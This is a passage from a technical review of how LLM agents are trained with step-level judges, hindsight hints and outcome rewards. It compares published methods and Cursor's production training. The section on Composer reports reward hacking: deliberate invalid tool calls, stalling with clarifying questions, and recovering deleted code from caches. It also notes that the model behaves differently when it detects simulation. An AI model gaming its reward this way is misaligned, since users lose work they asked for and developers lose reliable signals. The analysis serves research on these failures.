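Zhang and colleagues measured exact match, the share of answers that agree word for word with the reference answer, on four sets of questions that require combining facts. Their 3-billion-parameter (3B) agent averaged 34.3 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for the best 3B agent from Search-R1, a widely used method that trains search agents on outcomes. Without the judge's marks, the same training produced an average of 31.0 percent, so the marks account for only about 3 points of the gap. They also added about 3 points for the 7B agent, which rose from 35.3 to 38.4 percent.

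Some of this gain may come from more stable training. Training on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 steps, and the researchers tested the last version saved before a collapse. With the marks, training continued and accuracy kept rising.

They also report that agents trained with a larger, 30-billion-parameter judge did better on average. That holds for the 3B agent, which reached 36.5 percent, but the 7B agent's average fell from 38.4 to 37.7. The drop comes entirely from one question set, Bamboogle. Scores there move in steps of 0.8 points, which fits a test of 125 questions, so the drop on that set amounts to eight answers.

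When the judge was the same size as the agent, each training step took 16 percent longer than with Search-R1 for the 3B agent. For the 7B agent, each step took slightly less time than with Search-R1, which the researchers attribute to fewer redundant searches. The 30B judge added 23 to 30 percent. Loading a second model also takes more memory.

#### Finding the first wrong step

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, apply step labels to an agent that operates desktop software by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. Their judge doesn't have a reference answer. It looks at all the screenshots from a run and reports whether the run succeeded, where any redundant steps began, and which step was the first wrong one. A simple rule converts the report into labels:

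- If the run succeeded without redundant steps, every step is good.
- If it succeeded but redundant steps began at some point, the steps before that point are good.
- If it failed, the steps before the first error are good and the step with the error is bad.

The steps after the first error get no label. If the judge marks the purchasing agent's recommendation as the first error, the nine earlier steps become good examples, which matches the measured drops in value. If it marks the initial search instead, for finding too few suppliers, the seven look-ups are left out of training even though they were correct. Choosing the wrong step as the first error can therefore change the labels of the whole run.

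Sun and colleagues train on each good step separately. The model receives the recorded screenshot and proposes its next action eight times. Each proposal earns 1 point if it is the same type of action as the recorded one, and up to 1 more for being close to it, for example by clicking near the same place or typing similar text. GRPO then compares the eight proposals. This removes one obstacle to using GRPO in deployment, because the developer needs eight attempts at a single step on a saved screen instead of eight runs of the user's request. But the reward measures resemblance to one recorded action, so a different click that works equally well earns little.

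For a bad step, an extra term in the training objective makes the wrong action less likely:

total loss = GRPO loss on good steps + 0.2 × penalty on bad steps

The penalty's weight, 0.2, had to be chosen carefully. On tasks in the code editor VS Code, the agent succeeded 34.8 percent of the time without the penalty, 37.7 percent with a weight of 0.2 and 23.1 percent with a weight of 0.8.

A language model generated the training tasks, and the researchers tested the agent on five applications from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that programs can check. Success rose from 11.3 to 32.2 percent when they trained a separate model for each application. Two earlier methods, DigiRL and WebRL, reached 21.8 percent when given only the same judge's verdict on each whole run. Those methods also train a second model to estimate how promising a situation is, so the comparison doesn't isolate the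 effect of the step labels. Sun and colleagues then trained one general model on 3,500 successful runs of the five specialists and repeated the reinforcement learning. The general model reached 34.5 percent, the figure in their abstract, compared with 74.5 percent for people.

The most informative experiment changed the judge. The researchers had built theirs by fine-tuning a 7B model on 860 runs that GPT-4o had annotated, keeping only annotations whose verdict agreed with OSWorld's own checker. When they used a much larger but untuned 72B model instead, training made the agent worse than it had been at the start:

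| Judge and training method | Success on VS Code tasks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 13.0% |
| Untuned 72B judge, imitating good steps | 10.1% |
| Untuned 72B judge, GRPO on good steps | 11.6% |
| Tuned 7B judge, imitating good steps | 23.2% |
| Tuned 7B judge, GRPO on good steps | 34.8% |
| Tuned 7B judge, GRPO and the penalty | 37.7% |

Training on step labels can thus be worse than no training at all, and a larger judge doesn't guarantee good labels. Checked outcomes contributed to *SEAgent* indirectly. They came only from tasks in the Chrome browser, but the tuned judge also worked on other applications.

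Preparing the judge took 2,000 training iterations on eight high-end processors. Training the agents took another 1,000 iterations on eight processors in each of three phases, plus the computation for the judge to examine every screenshot.

### Writing a hint

A written hint can show the model what it should have done, which a mark of "bad" can't. A technique called self-distillation turns the hint into a training signal. The developer runs the same model with and without the hint in its prompt and compares the probabilities it gives to each token. Training then moves the probabilities of the model without the hint (the student) toward those of the model with it (the teacher), so the student learns to act as if it had read the hint. Cursor trains Composer 2.5 this way.

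#### Hints from the user's next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people are using it. A judge sees one response from the agent and what came next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output, and votes +1, −1 or 0 on the response. If what came next contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences.

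The loss adds the two signals for each token:

loss = loss from the vote + loss from the hint

The system uses the vote directly as the advantage, because each user request produces only one response and there are no others to compare it with. To train on the hint, the system takes the student's four most likely tokens at each position and raises the student's probability for those that are more likely under the teacher, while lowering it for those that are less likely. The adjustment grows with the difference between the two log-probabilities, which the system caps so that no single token dominates the update. The judge writes up to three hints, and the system uses the one for which the teacher's and student's most likely tokens match most closely, because training becomes unstable when a hint makes their predictions very different.

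This design is the closest of these methods to real deployment because it needs no reference answer, second attempt or final verdict. But the judge grades each action using only what came immediately after it. Suppose the purchasing agent's user replies, "That's above my cap, look for more suppliers." The judge votes −1 and writes a useful hint, but both apply to the recommendation, the last thing the agent did before the reply. The initial search has already received its own vote, and the judge is instructed to score a tool call positively if the tool returns a result without an error. It is also instructed to treat any request for a change as negative feedback, so an action also gets a −1 when the user simply changes their mind.

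Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users simulated by a language model: a student who disliked answers that looked AI-generated, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher who wanted friendly ones. All three worked on school mathematics problems. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the user's preference three times in a row. The table gives averages across the three users. Mem0 and Cognee store notes about the user and don't train the model.

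| Method | One model shared by all users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints helped when combined with votes but were slow on their own, which the researchers attributed to how few messages contain a usable correction. For a single user, training was no faster than storing notes. The choice of hint also mattered. With a 32B model as the agent, votes and hints together took 12.5 sessions, but 16.1 when the hint was picked at random from the candidates, slightly worse than the 15.8 for votes alone.

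These preferences concern style, which can be judged from a single reply, so the experiment is weak evidence about assigning credit over a long run. A separate experiment used longer tasks and added votes on each step to a checker's outcome reward. Accuracy on competition mathematics with a code tool rose from 0.19 to 0.25, and success on desktop tasks rose from 0.31 to 0.33, although the desktop test used tasks from the training set.

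Training the 4B assistant took eight processors. Four updated the model, two served it to users, and two handled the judge and the hinted probabilities. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback from users could corrupt a model that learns from it directly.

#### Hints from the reference answer

In *HindSearch*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a search agent much like the one in *CriticSearch*. After each failed attempt, a frozen 27B judge receives the run and the reference answer, and writes at most 50 words about what the agent should have done.

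In their example, the question was who directed the 1985 film *Brazil*. The agent searched for "director of Brazil", found pages about Brazilian cinema and Brazilian officials, and answered Glauber Rocha, a Brazilian director. The judge wrote that the agent had confused the film with the country and should have included the year and the word "film" in its first query.

Liu and colleagues place this hint in front of every search in the failed run. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent from before training. For each token in a failed query, let ℓS be the log-probability that the student gives it and ℓT the log-probability that the teacher gives it after reading the hint. M is the set of all such tokens, and |M| is how many there are:

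hint loss = −(1/|M|) × sum over M of [clamp(ℓT − ℓS, 0, 1) × ℓS]

total loss = GRPO loss + 0.01 × hint loss

The clamp turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1, and training treats the result as a fixed weight. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4. The difference in log-probabilities is about 0.69, so training raises the token's probability with a weight of 0.69. If the teacher instead gives it 0.1, the weight is 0 and the hint has no effect on that token.

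Going by this formula, the loss covers only the tokens the agent wrote. The words "1985 film" appeared in none of its queries, so the loss can't directly make them more likely. It can only reinforce the parts of a failed query that the hint supports. The loss in *OpenClaw-RL* also covers likely alternatives, which seems to matter there, since training took 31.0 sessions instead of 10.3 when Wang and colleagues restricted their loss to the tokens the agent wrote. Liu and colleagues found the opposite on search questions, where a loss modeled on *OpenClaw-RL* did worse than their own.

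A judge that sees the answer may reveal it in a hint. In the *Brazil* example, one of the judge's suggested queries contains the director's name, Terry Gilliam. An agent trained on such hints might try to search for answers it could not yet know. Liu and colleagues reply that the loss excludes the agent's final answers. They add that accuracy rose by about the same amount on the two question sets used in training (5.85 points) as on the five others (5.80 points), which would be unlikely if the agent were memorizing answers.

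The agent averaged 39.4 percent exact match over the seven sets, and a second training run with a different random seed gave 39.2. The table shows the effect of several changes to the method.

| Configuration (3B agent) | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method with a DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge | 39.6% |
| Full method with the standard 27B judge | 39.4% |
| Hint given only at the earliest critical search | 35.5% |
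| 7B judge | 34.8% |
| Judge without the reference answer | 34.7% |
| Search-R1, the strongest baseline trained on outcomes alone | 33.6% |
| Loss modeled on *OpenClaw-RL* | 32.7% |

None of these ablations removes only the hints. The 5.8-point gain therefore comes from a comparison with another method's agent. Such comparisons can be very misleading. In *CriticSearch*, most of the 3B agent's lead over Search-R1 remained after the researchers removed the judge. Liu and colleagues used the same model, search engine and training data for every method, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

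The result for hints at a single search is some evidence against the theory behind step-level credit. If hindsight helped mainly by identifying the step that mattered, a hint at only that step should work best, but it scored 3.9 points lower than the same kind of hint repeated at every search. Liu and colleagues suggest that many failures, such as splitting the question up badly, concern the whole run rather than any one query. The judge may also have picked the wrong search. Either way, the successful version gives the model a general lesson about the run and doesn't assign credit to particular steps.

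The method was also fragile. Training collapsed within 79 steps when the researchers used a larger 7B model as the teacher. It also collapsed when the judge labeled individual tokens. Merging the hint and the outcome into a single advantage made training collapse too, because the two often pushed the same token in opposite directions. The version that worked added only about 15 percent to the time per training step, partly because the judge reads just the failed runs.

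### Comparing probabilities before and after

Marks and hints both depend on a judge's opinion. Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019 for reinforcement learning in general, uses probabilities instead. It asks how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restate the method and adapt it to language models. For a task with a single reward at the end, and leaving out the discount for delay, the estimated value of an action is:

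value of action a in state s = [h(a | s, outcome) ÷ π(a | s)] × reward

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and h(a | s, outcome) is the probability that it took a in s, given how the run ended.

Suppose the purchasing agent has compared seven prices, all above the cap, in 200 similar runs. In 50 of them it looks for an eighth supplier, and 35 of those runs succeed. In the other 150 it recommends the cheapest supplier found so far, and 15 succeed because the user accepts the price anyway. The probability of searching further is 50/200, or 0.25. Among the 50 successful runs (35 + 15), that probability is 35/50, or 0.7. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.7 ÷ 0.25, or 2.8. For the immediate recommendation, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.75, or 0.4.

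A successful run earns a reward of 1, so each action's credit equals its ratio, which is 2.8 for the further search and 0.4 for the immediate recommendation. Multiplying these ratios by the overall success rate of 0.25 gives 0.7 and 0.1, the success rates of the two actions. The method therefore recovers the value of each action from finished runs, without restarting any of them. An action the agent always takes, such as the opening search, has a ratio of 1 and gets no extra credit.

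Estimating h is difficult. The 2019 method trains a separate model to do it. A language agent can write an unlimited number of different actions and rarely reaches the same state 200 times, so there are few repeated cases to count.

HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, uses the agent's own model. It adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates how probable the model then finds the text of each action, averaged over its tokens. This gives a score between 0 and 1 for each step. HCAPO then divides by the average score of the run:

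ratio for step t = score of step t ÷ mean score of all steps in the run

The HCAPO paper argues that the probability beforehand is hard to calculate, and correctly states that it equals the average of the probabilities afterwards over all possible outcomes. But HCAPO averages over the steps of one run instead, which is a different quantity and can give the opposite result. The table compares the two ratios for three steps of a successful run, using invented probabilities.

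| Step | Probability beforehand | Probability given success | Original ratio | HCAPO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a price | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Compare the prices | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Search for an eighth supplier | 0.25 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 0.81 |

The original ratio singles out the step that made the difference, while HCAPO ranks that step last because the other two are more predictable. Tan and colleagues define a redundant action as one with a score of 0.9 or less, and the search for the eighth supplier would fit that definition. An action's probability before the outcome is known is also available, since the model assigns one to every action it writes and GRPO's update uses it.

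HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the reward, standardizes the result across the group, and adds it to the GRPO advantage with a weight. Multiplying by the reward creates a second limitation, because if a failed run earns a reward of 0, the product is 0 for every step, however large the ratio. HCAPO can therefore separate useful from useless steps in successful runs, but it can't give extra credit to the correct look-ups in a failed one.

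The method still outperformed GRPO on two benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 7B agent succeeded 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.6 percent for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 73.8 and 66.1 percent, and the agent's runs took about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. The calculation took only 8.3 percent of the training time, because the model only scores existing text.

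But GiGPO, a rival method that compares runs at similar states and uses no hindsight, reached 90.8 and 72.8 percent. HCAPO scored 0.6 and 1.0 points higher, which is less than the variation between its own three training runs. Tan and colleagues also took the rivals' results from earlier papers. On question answering with search, they report an average of 48.3 percent for HCAPO and 47.2 for GiGPO, but HCAPO's seven scores average 47.3. The experiments are better evidence for giving steps different credit than for using hindsight to do it.

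### Results without a reference answer

*CriticSearch* and *HindSearch* each include a test in which the judge reads the finished run but not the reference answer. These are the most useful results for deployment, and both show a much smaller gain.

| Average exact match | Outcome only | Judge without the answer | Judge with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticSearch, 7B agent | 35.3% | 36.6% | 38.4% |
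| HindSearch, 3B agent | 33.6% | 34.7% | 39.4% |

Removing the answer cut the gain from 3.1 to 1.3 points in *CriticSearch* and from 5.8 to 1.1 points in *HindSearch*. The *CriticSearch* result depends heavily on Bamboogle, which is so small that a few answers move the average. Across the other three sets, the judge added 2.0 points with the answer and 1.4 without it, so most of the benefit remained.

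Liu and colleagues' experiment shows the value of knowing the right answer, and it suggests that knowing only how a run ended adds little to the outcome reward. They take the result as evidence that the improvement comes from hindsight, but the judge without the answer also had hindsight, since it had read the whole run and knew that the run had failed. They acknowledge that the judge's hints were also less specific without the answer, which makes the effects of the answer and of more specific hints hard to separate.

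Even these tests are more favorable than deployment, because the reference answer still determined the outcome reward. In *HindSearch*, it also determined which runs the judge criticized. HCAPO relied on programs that checked whether each task succeeded. Only *SEAgent* and the personal-assistant experiments in *OpenClaw-RL* trained agents without a reference answer or a checker. *SEAgent* reported the larger improvement, but it started from a weak agent and used a judge that the researchers had tuned on checked runs.

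How much a missing answer hurts the grading probably depends on the task. A judge can often spot a repeated search or a click on the wrong button from the run alone, but it is much harder to spot what the agent failed to find. Even a judge who has the user's complaint about the price can't tell from the purchasing run whether the agent should have looked for an eighth supplier.

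## The case for training on outcomes alone

Relabeling and retrospective grading both add a language model's judgment to the record of a run. Developers who train on outcomes alone argue that this judgment introduces errors and is unnecessary with enough runs.

Supporters argue that a user who keeps an edit or orders the part that the purchasing agent found shows what they wanted, while a judge can only predict it. Users sometimes react carelessly, but random carelessness weakens the signal without reversing it. Suppose 10 percent of users complain after a good run and 30 percent stay silent after a bad one. A judge with these error rates would have a J of 0.6. When a new version of the agent succeeds 10 percentage points more often, the share of runs without a complaint therefore rises by 6 points. A single run shows almost nothing about which version is better, but quadrupling the number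 of runs halves the random error.

A judge may make no more mistakes than users do, but its mistakes follow patterns in the text it reads. If it tends to approve any search that returns results, the agent learns to search more. Training on more runs reinforces this habit, because averaging removes only random errors.

Outcomes also assign credit to steps, given enough runs. Jackson and colleagues' company, Cursor, relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem, which Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains. In words:

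change that raises the average reward = average over many actions of (reward × change that makes the action more likely)

Over many runs, a step that helps becomes more likely, while the increases and decreases in the probability of a step that makes no difference cancel out, as they nearly do within a GRPO group. Nobody has to label either step. But the theorem requires the actions to come from the model being trained, so after each update the developer has to deploy the new version and collect new runs.

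### Cursor's production training

Cursor first trained this way on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain illustrates the reward with 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and other details. Each cycle of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab suits this method unusually well because feedback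 arrives immediately and applies to a single action.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes many actions before a user reacts. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how they train it on production use. They collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, convert the reactions into rewards, and update the model's weights. They then test the new version for regressions and release it if it passes. One cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Even so, they say that the objective is noisy and that making progress takes large batches.

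Cursor ran an A/B test that assigned users to different versions of Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent and latency fell by 10.3 percent. These are Cursor's own figures, and it didn't publish the number of users or the uncertainty, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence that the code itself improved. The test still shows that training on production outcomes can improve an agent that takes many steps. It doesn't show whether step labels would have improved the agent further, because Cursor didn't report a version trained with them.

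Training on production runs also removes the gap between simulated and real environments, an advantage that doesn't depend on noise. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one.

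Cursor combines outcome rewards with rewards for specific behaviors. In the simulated training that *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the final reward of a run applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries it makes of its own work when a run becomes too long for its memory. Training therefore makes summaries that lose important information less likely, without anyone grading them. Cursor also added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as leaving items on a to-do list unfinished. When the model began to write long reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, the developers could add another reward.

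### Why developers have avoided step rewards

The best-known statement of the position is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from two rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Training took 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

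DeepSeek had also tried a process reward model, a learned judge that scores intermediate steps, and abandoned it for three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned step judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, and retraining the judge takes more compute. DeepSeek presented these as lessons from early failures and said they don't prove the approach can't work.

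Steps are easier to define in agents' runs, because each tool call marks a boundary. Judging a step is still difficult, as the search for an eighth supplier shows. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) supports DeepSeek's point about the scale of human labeling. In the standard comparison, on mathematics problems, supervising each step clearly beat supervising only the final answer, but it required 800,000 human labels.

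DeepSeek's argument concerned outcomes that a program can check, so it is weaker support for training on users' reactions. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that its results depended on a reliable reward. Using a language model to compare short answers with reference answers also worked, but this approach generalized poorly to open-ended tasks. DeepSeek did use learned reward models to train R1 to be helpful, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The company later trained a model to grade mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) adds a second check on the grader to reduce the number of errors it invents.

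Later work gives more exact reasons for keeping rewards simple. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one over a five-part reward that gives partial credit for features such as format. The partial credit changed the order of 14.3 percent of the pairs of attempts within a group, and 87 percent of those changes were among wrong answers, so it mostly teaches the model to prefer one wrong answer to another. It also spreads out the rewards within a group, and because GRPO divides by that spread, the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one shrinks. These are good reasons to avoid partial credit for superficial features, but credit for real progress would still be valuable when every attempt in a group fails.

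*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that an agent that maximizes its total step reward is sure to maximize the outcome only if the best action always earns more than any inferior one. A judge that sees only the latest step can easily break this condition, for example by rewarding the purchasing agent for looking up the same supplier twice because both look-ups return a valid price. Such errors can outweigh the outcome reward. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), 44.1 percent of a video-editing agent's runs were cut off with a fixed step reward, compared with 0.3 percent with outcomes alone.

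One kind of step reward is safe in theory. In potential-based shaping, the reward for each step is the change in a score assigned to the agent's situation. Repeating a look-up doesn't change the situation, so it adds no reward. Over a whole run, the changes add up to the difference between the first and last scores, so the agent can't collect reward by looping through the same situations. This guarantee requires an outcome reward too, so shaping can supplement that reward but not replace it.

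Even developers who build their reward on outcomes often use a judge to measure them. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with a judge that compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives partial credit. The reward also penalizes wasteful behavior, such as reasoning that uses up its token limit without producing an action or a correct answer. When computing advantages, *Long-MDR* omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that small inconsistencies in the judge's scores don't become large training signals. The Composer 2 developers omit it too, because when every attempt in a group is equally correct, the division magnifies trivial differences in behavior.

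### How Composer exploited its reward

*VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to exploit when the verifier is trustworthy. In production, the verifier consists of users' reactions and the code that turns them into rewards. Composer exploited that code in two ways.

Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

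In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more, and without a fix Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

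Both exploits let the model avoid having its work judged. Cursor has not published Composer's reward formula, but Tab's reward shows how this can happen. Tab earns 0 for showing nothing, which is better than the expected reward for a suggestion that users will probably reject. This is deliberate, because a programmer loses little when Tab shows nothing, but an agent has been asked to do a job. If a kept edit earned 1, a rejected edit earned −1 and a question earned 0, the agent would do better to ask a question whenever an edit had less than an even chance of being kept, and the user would get repeated questions instead of the work they asked for.

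These exploits weaken the argument that judges are the main danger, since neither involved a judge's opinion. More data wouldn't have helped, because the errors weren't random. Jackson and colleagues respond that cheating is harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulator, and that each exploit serves as a bug report. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is correct, but the exploits arose because the reward didn't capture what users want. Cursor discovered the problem with the questions by monitoring the edit rate. Developers who train on outcomes still need other measurements to check that the outcome means what they think it means.

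Models can also exploit outcomes that a program checks. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from software projects, had the model rebuild them, and then tested the result. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface.

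Choosing which user reactions to trust is also difficult. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model whose developers trained models to predict many kinds of reaction, including emoji responses and requests for a new answer. They kept only two signals, the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. They used these to select training examples and left the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

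### Fewer but clearer verdicts

Most of Composer's interactions are short, and users react within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will work for hours in the background and that feedback will become rarer but "crisper", because the user will evaluate a complete result instead of one edit.

Rarer feedback strengthens the case for step labels. If users check an agent's work every 15 minutes, 1,000 hours of work yield 4,000 verdicts. If they check every four hours, it yields 250, each covering 16 times as many steps. *h1* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which a task succeeds only if every step is correct. If each step is correct 90 percent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 35 percent of the time and a 60-step task 0.2 percent. In this model, training directly on long tasks requires exponentially more attempts than rewarding each step. Real agents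 can recover from errors, so the model probably exaggerates the difficulty of long tasks. In the model, starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them is as efficient as step rewards and needs only outcomes, but a developer who trains on production runs can't choose how long users' tasks are.

Long runs also delay user feedback. When a user returns after several hours, Cursor may already have released a newer version of the model, so the feedback applies to an outdated one.

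Step labels have to be more informative than user feedback, so clearer feedback weakens the case for them. Suppose users who inspect a complete result complain after 5 percent of good runs and stay silent after 10 percent of bad ones. Their J is 0.85, compared with 0.6 in the earlier example. A judge that was more informative than a hasty reaction to one edit may be less informative than a careful review of finished work, and it would have to read a much longer run.

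Even a clear verdict on a run doesn't identify the step that caused a failure. Wang and colleagues therefore argue for step labels, saying that outcome rewards leave most turns unsupervised. That overstates the problem, since GRPO trains every turn, though with the same signal for each turn in a run. Wang and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add step feedback to it, as Cursor does with its hints in Composer 2.5.

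### A thousand runs a month

The claim that noise averages out is most convincing for companies with Cursor's traffic. At 100,000 tokens per run, the low end for software repairs, two billion tokens would amount to 20,000 runs. Cursor would collect that many in five hours, while a firm with a thousand runs a month would need 20 months. To keep its data on-policy, the firm would also have to leave the model unchanged throughout. It couldn't confirm an improvement as small as Cursor's either, because with 500 runs on each side of an A/B test, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2.5 points between two models that both succeed 80 percent of the time.

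Such a firm can still use outcomes without retraining the agent by reinforcement learning, for example to choose between versions. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that modifies the code of a commercial recommendation service and decides whether to keep each change based on online A/B results, which it treats as the authoritative reward. A small firm could test a new prompt or a different underlying model in the same way, but it would detect only large improvements.

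Another approach is to train a small model to decide when the main one should act. Jain cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, which found that Copilot used a simple statistical model with 11 inputs to hide suggestions scoring below 15 percent. A model that small needs far less data than a language model. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) tested similar filters on real users. The filters improved the rates at which users accepted and canceled completions, although some of the measured effects were not statistically significant. A purchasing agent could have a filter that hands a request to a person when similar requests have usually ended in complaints. This would prevent some failures but wouldn't make the agent better at finding suppliers.

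A firm could also use its outcomes to train a judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small model to mark each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer is correct. The model is rewarded only for that prediction, but it learns to check steps better because doing so makes the prediction more accurate. Trained on 3,200 labeled solutions, about as many as the small firm's runs in three months, it scored 85.2 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. However, those solutions were known to be right or wrong, and none was an agent's run. Users' reactions would be noisier labels, and the judge could learn users' biases.

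Low volume makes human review practical. A thousand runs a month is about 45 per working day, few enough for staff to read a sample closely and check a judge's labels against their own. A company with millions of runs can read only a tiny fraction of them, and having a judge grade every step would be expensive, so it has another reason to rely on outcomes.

Small firms may eventually benefit from the traffic of large ones. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations, whose coding patterns differ from the average user's. The shared model would already have learned from everyone's runs, but the tailoring would have to rely on one organization's data, which would again be scarce for most organizations.

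## What relabeling learns when chance decided the result

When chance helps decide what a run achieves, hindsight relabeling has a proven systematic error that more data doesn't remove. A relabeled example exists only because the run reached its new goal. If an action sometimes reaches a goal by luck, relabeling counts each lucky attempt as an extra success for that goal and each unlucky attempt as a success for some other goal. The relabeled examples leave out the action's failures, so it looks more reliable than it is. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this a survivorship bias.

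### A lucky discount

Suppose the supplier that charges 10.20 euros sometimes gives a discount to customers who ask. If the purchasing agent emails to ask (action A), it gets a price below the 10-euro cap 20 percent of the time, depending on who reads the email. The agent could instead collect written quotes from every supplier in a trade directory. This always produces a price below the cap, but it takes so long that the learning algorithm, which gives delayed rewards less weight, assigns it a value of 0.5. The true value of asking is 0.2, so the agent should collect quotes.

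In each of 100 runs, the agent asks for a discount with the goal G, a price below 10 euros. The developer stores each run with its original goal and adds four copies whose goal is the result the run reached, a ratio that worked well in Hindsight Experience Replay. The 20 lucky runs reached G, so their 80 copies have G as their goal. The 80 unlucky runs ended at 10.20 euros, so their 320 copies have that price as their goal and add nothing to the records for G.

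| Records of action A with goal G | Reached G | Missed G |
|---|---|---|
| Original runs | 20 | 80 |
| Relabeled copies | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Asking now seems to succeed in 100 of 180 records, or 0.56. Collecting quotes always succeeds, so relabeling leaves its value at 0.5, and the algorithm prefers to ask. If an action succeeds with probability p and the developer adds k copies of each run, the general formula is:

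apparent success rate = p × (1 + k) ÷ (1 + k × p)

Collecting more runs doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of runs. Adding more relabeled copies makes the error larger, and with eight copies the apparent success rate rises to 0.69. With four copies, any gamble that works more than one time in six looks better than the safe action.

### Why the error disappears without chance

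Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that Hindsight Experience Replay is unbiased in deterministic environments if the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so knowing which goal the run reached adds no information about what the action does. This helps explain why relabeling worked so well in simulated robot tasks.

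Blier and Ollivier also show how relabeling fails when results are random. They take an environment with a finite number of states and add one action, which moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there. The action is a poor way to reach any particular goal. But wherever the agent lands, relabeling can make that place the goal, so the action seems to have worked. They prove that relabeling overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose it every time. They compare the error to hindsight bias in people.

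The paper's own algorithms remove the bias by calculating the contribution of rare rewards instead of waiting for the agent to collect them. However, their estimates vary more from sample to sample, and they learn less efficiently than relabeling in deterministic environments.

### Weighting the records

Schramm and colleagues keep relabeling but correct it by importance sampling, which gives each record a weight to compensate for how often the sampling method selects it. They mix relabeled records with records whose goals they draw at random, regardless of what the run reached. Let α be the share of records with random goals. Let c be the chance, when the agent acts, that relabeling will later select this goal, and let c′ be the same chance once the result of the action is known. The weight of a record is:

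weight = c ÷ [α × c + (1 − α) × c′]

In a set of 200 records of asking for a discount with goal G, suppose half are relabeled, so α is 0.5. All 100 relabeled records are successes. The other 100 have G as their goal whether or not the agent got the discount, so they contain 20 successes and 80 failures. Without weights, asking seems to succeed 60 percent of the time.

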